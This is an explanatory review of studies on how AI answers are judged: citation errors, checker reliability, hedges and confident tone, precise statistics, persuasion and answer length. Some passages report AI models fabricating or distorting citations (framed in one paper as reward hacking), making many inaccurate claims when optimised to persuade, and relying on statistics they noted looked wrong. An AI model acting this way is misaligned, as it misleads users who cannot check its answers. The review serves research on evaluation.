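A citation can reflect its source faithfully and still mislead if the source is poor. Seo and colleagues tested for this using questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert advice. They used an AI judge to assess whether each answer reflected its source and to classify the type of source. They then used a grid checked by panels of specialists to determine whether that type suited the subject, since a personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% distorted their source and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type of source.

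These two failures were nearly independent, which implies that only about half of the citations would avoid both. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but distorted its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) and distorted sources less often (12.3%). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that the credibility of the sources in AI Overviews was only weakly related to whether they supported the claims. A link to a respected institution is therefore weak evidence that the institution published what the answer attributes to it.

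The type of source is only a rough guide to reliability, since a blog can be right and an official page can be out of date. Poor citations also do not always mean a wrong answer. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten assistants reached the same conclusion, but Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs that mostly did not support the models' claims, while Anthropic's accurately cited the US National Institutes of Health.

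### How reliable are automatic checks?

Most of the recent rates come from software or AI judges, which also make mistakes. Even checking that a work exists is difficult, because no database covers everything. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automatic look-up matched human labels on only 46% of a sample. The software could not distinguish nonexistent works from those missing from its databases, or check whether a real work supported the claim.

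Warnings about fabricated citations are also less reliable when fabrication is rare, because even a very low rate of false alarms can then produce more false warnings than true ones. When software built by Xu, Qiu and colleagues flagged references in the models' lists, where about half were invalid, it was right in 392 of 400 sampled cases. In 2.2 million citations from published conference papers, where invalid references are rare, it flagged 2,530. Human checkers confirmed only 739 of these as invalid, while 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

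*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that judging whether a legal citation supports a claim is difficult even when the checker knows which authority it refers to, because a case on the right topic may not support the point. In *GANDR* (2026), an AI checker and human annotators labeled legal citations using the same four labels. The AI's label matched the humans' label 45.8% of the time, while two law-trained annotators agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. The AI and the humans often agreed that a citation lacked support but disagreed about how it failed.

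Other checkers have done much better. The checker in the Colombian study agreed with legal experts in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, and the checker for AI Overviews matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims. Success on one task evidently does not carry over to another, so each checker needs its own comparison with human labels.

A checker can also catch most errors by flagging many citations, including correct ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested a GPT-5 agent that caught 84.4% of the citation errors in a set of legal excerpts. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were right.

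Some disagreements come from different standards. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that taking a majority vote among several AI judges would not solve this, because the vote averages their standards without showing which one is correct.

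### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked

Two studies can give very different rates for the same model. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14% of its references in the study by Xu, Qiu and colleagues and 29% in the one by Naser. Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 46% in the first study and 34% in the second, so no single correction could convert one study's rates into the other's. The researchers asked about different fields, worded their requests differently and searched different databases. Xu, Qiu and colleagues also compared only titles, while Naser took authors and years into account.

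Whether partial support counts can matter even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of biomedical research agents, found that 37.4% of 4,649 real citations fully supported their claims and another 46.7% partly did. The support rate is therefore 37% if only full support counts, or 84% if partial support counts too. Using a different AI judge also lowered the share of citations to the wrong paper from 15.9% to 10.6%.

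Similar choices would change the scores of the Eiffel Tower answer. Counting only citations that fully support a claim on their own would cut its precision from 60% to 20%. If source A also gave the number of visitors, the method used for AI Overviews would count the claim about visitors as supported even though it has no citation, raising the share of supported claims from 50% to 75%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses another measure, "citation thoroughness", which is the share of all possible accurate citations that an answer includes. An answer can score poorly on this even if every claim has a supporting citation.

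Some studies report failures per citation and others per answer. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet distorted its source in 13.1% of citations, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distortion because the average answer had almost 13 citations. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited web addresses, and the missing pages may differ from the rest. Comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, since the models answer the same questions and are judged by the same checker.

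## Do confident wording and fluent prose make wrong answers pass as right?

Unlike a citation, a confident tone gives readers nothing to check. Experiments suggest that confident wording helps wrong answers pass as right, and that well-placed hedges help people reject them. But in the models researchers have tested, tone is only a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. There is much less direct evidence about fluent prose.

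### Errors that crowdworkers missed in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects people's ability to spot factual errors. They asked five language models (two from Cohere, plus Falcon, MPT and Llama 2) to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do everyday tasks. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some answers and cautious in others, and no such instruction for a baseline set. When asked how to make sloe gin, one of Cohere's models gave a recipe in its authoritative answer. In its cautious answer, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin.

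Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers, acting as the experts, marked a smaller sample. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline answers, while experts found fewer. Crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as experts did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

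The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. But lack of time to look things up can't fully explain why they missed errors, because some were visible on the page. Experts found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while crowdworkers found it in only 1.2%. At baseline, experts found it in 5.1% of answers and crowdworkers in 3.2%.

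The expert figures are imprecise because the samples were small. The percentages imply that experts found errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones. By a rough calculation, chance would not easily explain why the gap between crowdworkers and experts was wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but neither gap differs clearly from the baseline. The cautious answers were shorter, so length may account for part of the effect. Steyvers and colleagues varied both tone and length in a separate experiment.

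The models date from 2023, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind. The finding about crowdworkers should hold for longer than the error rates, because it is about how people read.

### How much does stated confidence change what people believe?

A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found a small effect. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

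Most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage or a change in wording, such as a claim that plant experts agree or a warning that few sources give the same instructions. Participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. In the same analysis, correct answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Stated confidence therefore shifted ratings about as much as correctness did, each by only about a sixth of a standard deviation.

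Only one of the four confidence signs used wording, and it referred to what other sources say, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the four signs in the effect of confidence. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust fell more on average among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41), though the first group may simply have started with more trust.

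The same researchers had earlier interviewed eight chatbot users, who understood AI confidence in different ways. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had already verified the answer and she would not need to check it.

Some phrases have much larger effects on behaviour. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an answer to a trivia question 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

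### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that gave no information about whether an answer was right. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most also saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of them wrong. In two groups, a random half of these answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", for one group or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but", for the other.

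Participants who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw first-person hedges. Accuracy was 63.9% without hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI were right 74.2% of the time, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm from an unreliable assistant.

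Random hedges can help by prompting people to look for evidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, even though the hedges themselves don't. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Kim and colleagues also estimated how often participants were right, depending on whether the AI was right and whether its answer had a hedge.

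| | No hedge | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| AI wrong, first-person group | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| AI right, impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| AI wrong, impersonal group | 32.8% | 48.0% |

In both groups, hedges helped people more when the AI was wrong than they hurt when it was right. If a hedge lowers accuracy by c points when the AI is right and raises it by g points when the AI is wrong, random hedging helps overall only if the AI's error rate is above c / (c + g). This threshold is 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, for first-person hedges and 43% for impersonal hedges. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. If it had been wrong only 10% of the time, the same hedges would have made people slightly less accurate.

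These estimates are exploratory. Within each group, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between answers with and without a hedge. Accuracy was clearly better only when comparing people who saw first-person hedges with people who saw none. One possible reason is that hedges on some answers made people more careful with the rest. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

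First-person hedges also lowered people's reported willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A developer who wants people to keep using a product therefore has a reason to avoid such hedges, even if they make users more accurate.

### Hedges placed on wrong answers

If hedges appear mainly on wrong answers, they can do more good and less harm. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recorded puzzle games in which a person who knew the target pattern told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. The 210 participants read these conversations and decided whether they would accept the AI's latest move. Only 36% of the moves were correct, and most participants could not see the board.

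| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Messages that described the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Descriptions, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Descriptions, with hedges based on the AI's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

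People who read the original messages accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the piece helped them notice mistakes, and hedging wrong moves helped further. Hedging lowered acceptance of those moves from 59% with the description alone to 34%. People who saw well-placed hedges rejected wrong moves nearly as often as people who could see the board.

The researchers could place these hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong. For another group, they used a method that a real system could use. They had the AI estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. These hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% were on wrong moves. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, random placement would have done almost as well.

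Acceptance of wrong moves with these hedges fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant. Acceptance of correct moves with hedges fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues did not test the second drop separately, and the 18-point decline across all correct moves was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The harm from misplaced hedges is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

Both this experiment and the medical one tested hedges that gave little or no indication of whether an answer was right, but only the medical one found a clear benefit. This is most likely because its participants could look up the answer when a hedge made them doubtful. The puzzle participants could use only the conversation, so doubt made them reject good moves as well as bad ones. They were also judging recorded moves with no consequences, and people may respond differently in a live task.

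### Does tone carry information in current models?

Hedges in current models are only weakly informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

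Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, but only 2.1% used assertive words such as "definitely". The other 73.2% were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely". The typical wrong answer was therefore less emphatic than the answers Hosking and colleagues produced with their assertive instruction.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But hedges were too rare to help a reader much. Someone who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would have judged about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 56% for someone who accepted everything.

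Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.56. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%.

Leaving a key detail out of a question made the answers less accurate but did not significantly increase hedging in the wrong ones. Requests for the missing information were a more common sign of the problem, and came in response to 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When the models did answer, only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or an assumption about it.

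Instructions to answer concisely may have discouraged the models from hedging, and none of them was proprietary. Poelitz and colleagues did test proprietary models on the puzzle task. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 used general hedges in fewer than 1% of cases. When given the puzzle as an image, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, more often than the other two.

Earlier research found a similar mismatch. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak relationship between how assertive GPT-4o's explanations sounded and a measure of its internal certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that models hedged little and used hedging words inconsistently, though one study reduced the mismatch through fine-tuning.

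### Fluent prose

Fluency and confidence are different cues. "I am not sure, but the People's Republic may date from 1947" is fluent but sounds unsure, while "Definitely is 1947 the year of founding" sounds confident but is clumsy. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to vary how well an answer reads while keeping its claims and how confident it sounds the same.

Research on AI answers offers little evidence about fluent prose. Reber and Schwarz's experiment with coloured text varied how easy statements were to see, which is only loosely related to how well a paragraph reads. Hosking and colleagues planned to study grammar and spelling errors, but these occurred in only about 1% of answers, too few to analyse.

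Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the language, which differs from fluency because difficult words can make a text harder to read. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of the answers in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language, not a significant difference. Experts found errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones. Complex language did not noticeably mislead the crowdworkers about facts, and the complex answers may have been slightly more accurate.

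In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. Evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Some wrong answers passed as credible because they were well written. But this evidence is observational. The study did not vary fluency on its own, so it cannot separate the effect of good prose from that of clear structure or plausible citations.

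Fluency probably can't help people much in choosing between two AI answers, since nearly all AI answers are fluent. But it could make AI answers in general seem more reliable than they are, especially to people who have learned to associate polished writing with careful work.

### When is it reasonable to penalise a hedge?

A rater may be right to mark down a hedged answer. Some hedges are vague, and a model that hedges everything doesn't help users decide what to check. The cautious reply about sloe gin did not answer the question. The puzzle game results also suggest that badly placed hedges can lead people to reject correct answers.

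The figures from Sadi and colleagues also support this view. Hedged answers were wrong more often, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would do better to choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one, at least if both came from models like these.

However, this does not explain what the crowdworkers did in the experiment on tone, because they were looking for factual errors and the figures leave out refusals. A vague answer may deserve a low score for usefulness, but being vague does not make it factually wrong. The experts found fewer errors in the cautious answers, probably because those answers made fewer claims. Hedging can therefore go with more errors when a model hedges spontaneously and with fewer when it is instructed to be cautious, so a fixed penalty for hedging cannot suit both cases.

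Penalizing hedges can make sense when choosing an answer but can be harmful in training. Suppose two answers both wrongly give 1947 as the founding year of the People's Republic of China, but one adds that the date may be wrong. The hedged answer is better because it gives the reader a reason to check. A rater who prefers the unhedged answer rewards the model for dropping the warning without fixing the error. Reward models also appear to score hedged answers lower.

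A fairer rule would penalise hedges on correct answers and reward them on wrong ones. To apply it, raters must know which answers are correct. Poelitz and colleagues knew this when they placed their most helpful hedges, but people who rate AI answers often do not.

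## Do precise numbers and added detail make a claim more believable?

Precise numbers and extra facts often make people and AI models rely more on a source, even when the numbers are impossible or the facts are wrong. But most of this evidence concerns choices of adviser, estimates by AI models and changes in political attitudes. Fewer studies collected direct ratings of how accurate an answer seems.

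### The arithmetic of added detail

Adding a detail to an answer can never make it more likely that everything in the answer is true. For any two claims A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 95%, if they are always all true or all false together. An exact number is also more likely to be wrong than a rough one, because "about 60 dollars" fits a range of prices and "63 dollars" fits only one.

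Detail can still be fair evidence for an answer's main claim, because people who know a subject can usually say more about it. Suppose half of all speakers are informed. Each claim is 95% likely to be true if the speaker is informed and 50% likely if not, and the claims are otherwise independent. A detailed answer adds five details to the main claim. Informed speakers give detailed answers 80% of the time. The table compares the results when uninformed speakers give them 20% of the time and when they also give them 80% of the time.

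| | Main claim true | Everything true |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed speakers give details 20% of the time: detailed answer | 86% | 59% |
| Uninformed speakers give details 20% of the time: bare answer | 59% | 59% |
| Uninformed speakers give details 80% of the time: detailed answer | 73% | 38% |
| Uninformed speakers give details 80% of the time: bare answer | 73% | 73% |

If a speaker's details come from knowledge of the subject, a listener has good reason to put more trust in the main claim of a detailed answer, but not to believe every detail. Details given without a good basis are no evidence about the main claim and only add chances to be wrong. A language model can easily produce dates and figures of this second kind, so its answers may be closer to that case.

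Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that precision gave information beyond the confidence people reported. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain that listeners trust precision because conversational norms lead them to expect a cooperative speaker to give an exact number only when it is warranted and useful. In their earlier experiments, precision did not influence listeners who had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty.

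### Precise numbers as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested how people respond to precise numbers in two experiments published in 2014. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes how 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each answerer was. Some answers were exact (e.g. 2,611 miles) and others round (e.g. 2,600 miles). The students judged people who gave more significant digits to be more confident.

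In the other experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items in a game modelled on *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices, some round ($60) and some precise ($63). Participants then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had given precise numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that this preference rests on apparent confidence, which may not reflect expertise. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite earlier research that also found a preference for advisers who give more precise estimates.

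Neither experiment asked participants whether the precise answers were true. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* came closer to asking this and found the opposite effect. People found estimates of their risk more believable as whole numbers than with decimal places. A possible reason is the "congruence principle" described in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, that an estimate should be only as precise as the outcome is predictable. Someone could know the exact value of a distance or a price, but a person's chance of illness given to a tenth of a percent may seem too precise.

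Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested the effect of detail in AI answers on 304 US participants. Participants rated how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading a response. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. But the detailed responses had more facts, statistics and citations, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The AI's answers in the fact-checking task were all correct, so the experiment also cannot show whether detail makes wrong answers more believable.

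### Impossible statistics in a group chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether AI models check the statistics they rely on. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a best estimate. In one scenario, investors discuss what share of its customers a company retains. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers put the figure at 45% to 48%, while an analyst says 75%. The others are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

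The researchers varied how the analyst presented the estimate. The analyst either gave the claim alone or added a suitable method, such as an analysis of 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts. The method came with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. In two other versions, the analyst used technical jargon from a method that did not suit the task.

For each planted flaw, the table shows the lowest and highest rates at which the six models identified that specific flaw when they saw only the analyst's message and were told to review it.

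| Scenario | Valid statistic | Impossible statistic | Flaw identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% | 74.97% to 75.03% | 95–100% |
| Advertising return | p-value of 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0–23% |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation of 0.71 | 0.97 | 20–97% |

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is, and one as narrow as 0.06 percentage points would require about eight million accounts instead of 2,400. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the advertising had no effect. There are 3,432 ways to divide the campaign's 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The correlation is better called implausible than impossible, because the researchers put its ceiling at about 0.75 but also note published values as high as 0.87.

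All six models criticised every message they reviewed, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only criticism of the specific flaw. By this measure, most models could recognise the flaws about retention and disease, but hardly any recognised the one about advertising.

To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers calculated:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

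In the retention example, the other sources average 46%, so an estimate of 46% scores 0, 75% scores 1, and an estimate halfway between the two scores 0.5. The next table shows how much influence an analyst who disagreed with everyone else had, averaged over the three scenarios. The last two columns come from a test in which the models were also told to check that each source's statistics were consistent.

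| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, told to verify | Impossible, told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without the extra instruction, impossible statistics influenced the models nearly as much as valid ones, but much of this influence came from the description of the method. Adding valid statistics to that description increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. The unsuitable jargon added very little, so technical language alone was not enough to sway the models.

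The results also differed between scenarios, which the averages don't show. Another analysis, which included chats where some sources agreed with the analyst, measured the analyst's share of all four sources' influence. In the retention scenario, this share for Opus was 60% with the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. For Sonnet, the shares were 44%, 66% and 44%. These models therefore gave the analyst no extra weight for impossible statistics, the easiest flaw to see, although a careful reader might have trusted the analyst less for reporting them. In the disease scenario, Opus gave the analyst more weight with the implausible correlation (84%) than with the valid one (75%). A higher correlation normally indicates stronger evidence, so it would make sense for a model that missed the flaw to give the analyst more weight.

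A number can also pull an estimate towards it without seeming credible, an effect known as anchoring. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. Depending on the model, they chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst made a bare claim. When asked which source they trusted least, the models named the analyst with impossible statistics at most 10% of the time. Anchoring therefore can't explain the whole effect. In the retention scenario, though, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics and only 52% of the time with impossible ones.

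Models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a statistic looked wrong but relied on it anyway. Sonnet questioned the impossible retention interval in 29% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one trace it wrote "Something seems off" about the interval, then gave an estimate close to the analyst's. An AI judge classified the traces, and its labels for questioning agreed only moderately with a human's, so these rates are approximate.

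Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to verify make models more sceptical in general, because models that lowered their trust in impossible statistics also lowered it in valid ones. This is true of most of the models, but Opus became much better at distinguishing the two, and the gap between its scores for valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.20. A checklist that named the kinds of flaw to look for produced gaps of 0.22 to 0.28 for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The researchers note that such a checklist is unrealistic because its writer has to know in advance what is wrong.

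The weakness does not seem to come from preference training. OLMo 3's developers released versions from several stages of post-training. The gap between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning, still 0.02 after preference optimisation, and 0.06 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### More claims, more persuasion

Detail can also mean more separate facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in conversations between 76,977 UK adults and 19 AI models. Each model argued for a position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's values or giving facts and evidence.

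The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The researchers randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so other differences between the strategies could explain part of this association.

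A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When told to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The instruction also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. These figures imply about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

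Changes to the models had similar effects. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed all the differences between the two versions, so the cause is unclear.

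More accurate models were not always less persuasive. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate and had no significant effect on persuasion. False claims also did not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

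Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Even if each claim had an independent 95% chance of being true, there would be only a 15% chance that all 37 were true.

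When the researchers limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Because the limit also changed length and speed, this result does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. But in an analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage.

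### From attitude change to perceived accuracy

These persuasion experiments measured attitude change, not perceived accuracy. Someone can believe every claim made for a policy and still oppose it, or come to support it despite doubting several of the claims. Learning relevant facts is also a good reason to change one's mind, so a larger change of opinion does not show that detail misled anyone. We therefore cannot use the results to estimate how much an extra fact or an exact figure would raise a rater's accuracy score.

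*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) sets out two possibilities. True claims could be easier to argue for because they have more good evidence behind them, or claims that merely sound factual might persuade just as well. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This rating is the study's closest measure of perceived accuracy, and the weak correlation suggests that raters who do not check an answer will miss many of its false details.

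People may be more careful when they have a reason for suspicion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave a newer model the 2025 instruction to persuade with facts and evidence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who received no disclosure, but by only 6.3 points among those who learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and saw its instructions. This fits Zhang and Schwarz's account, in which detail loses its influence once listeners doubt the speaker's motives, although the experiment did not compare detailed messages with plain ones. A label saying only that the content came from AI made no meaningful difference.

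## Are longer answers judged more accurate?

People who cannot check an answer tend to believe it more when it has a longer explanation, even if the extra text doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer answers also tend to win votes on leaderboards, but those votes measure preference, and voters may want the extra information.

### Longer explanations for the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 US participants each judge 40 answers from one AI model, estimating the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

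In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 participants read explanations that varied in stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations of confidence and length, so differences between the questions should not explain the results.

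Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none (Bayes factor above 100). A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. It measures the strength of the evidence, not how much confidence a longer explanation adds.

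Long explanations did not make participants better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% with no explanation and 50% by chance. The Bayes factor for the difference between the two conditions was 0.23, so the data are about four times as likely if there is no real difference as if there is one.

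However, the long and short explanations differed in more than length, because the models wrote them separately. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. In its short, unsure explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure of the right option and then endorsed a different one, which gave readers good reason to doubt it. The long explanations also contained more reasoning, which might have helped an expert.

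These participants mostly could not. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, and chose the AI's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those same questions. The trivia participants were told not to look anything up, so the results may not apply to people who check.

Statements of confidence could help participants if they matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this internal confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers, then kept only the ratings for which the stated confidence happened to match the estimate. The table shows how often a correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

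| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Participants, default explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Participants, matching statements of confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

The last row is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to fit the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the figure for GPT-3.5 was 65%, still above the 59% for default explanations.

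### How leaderboards correct for length

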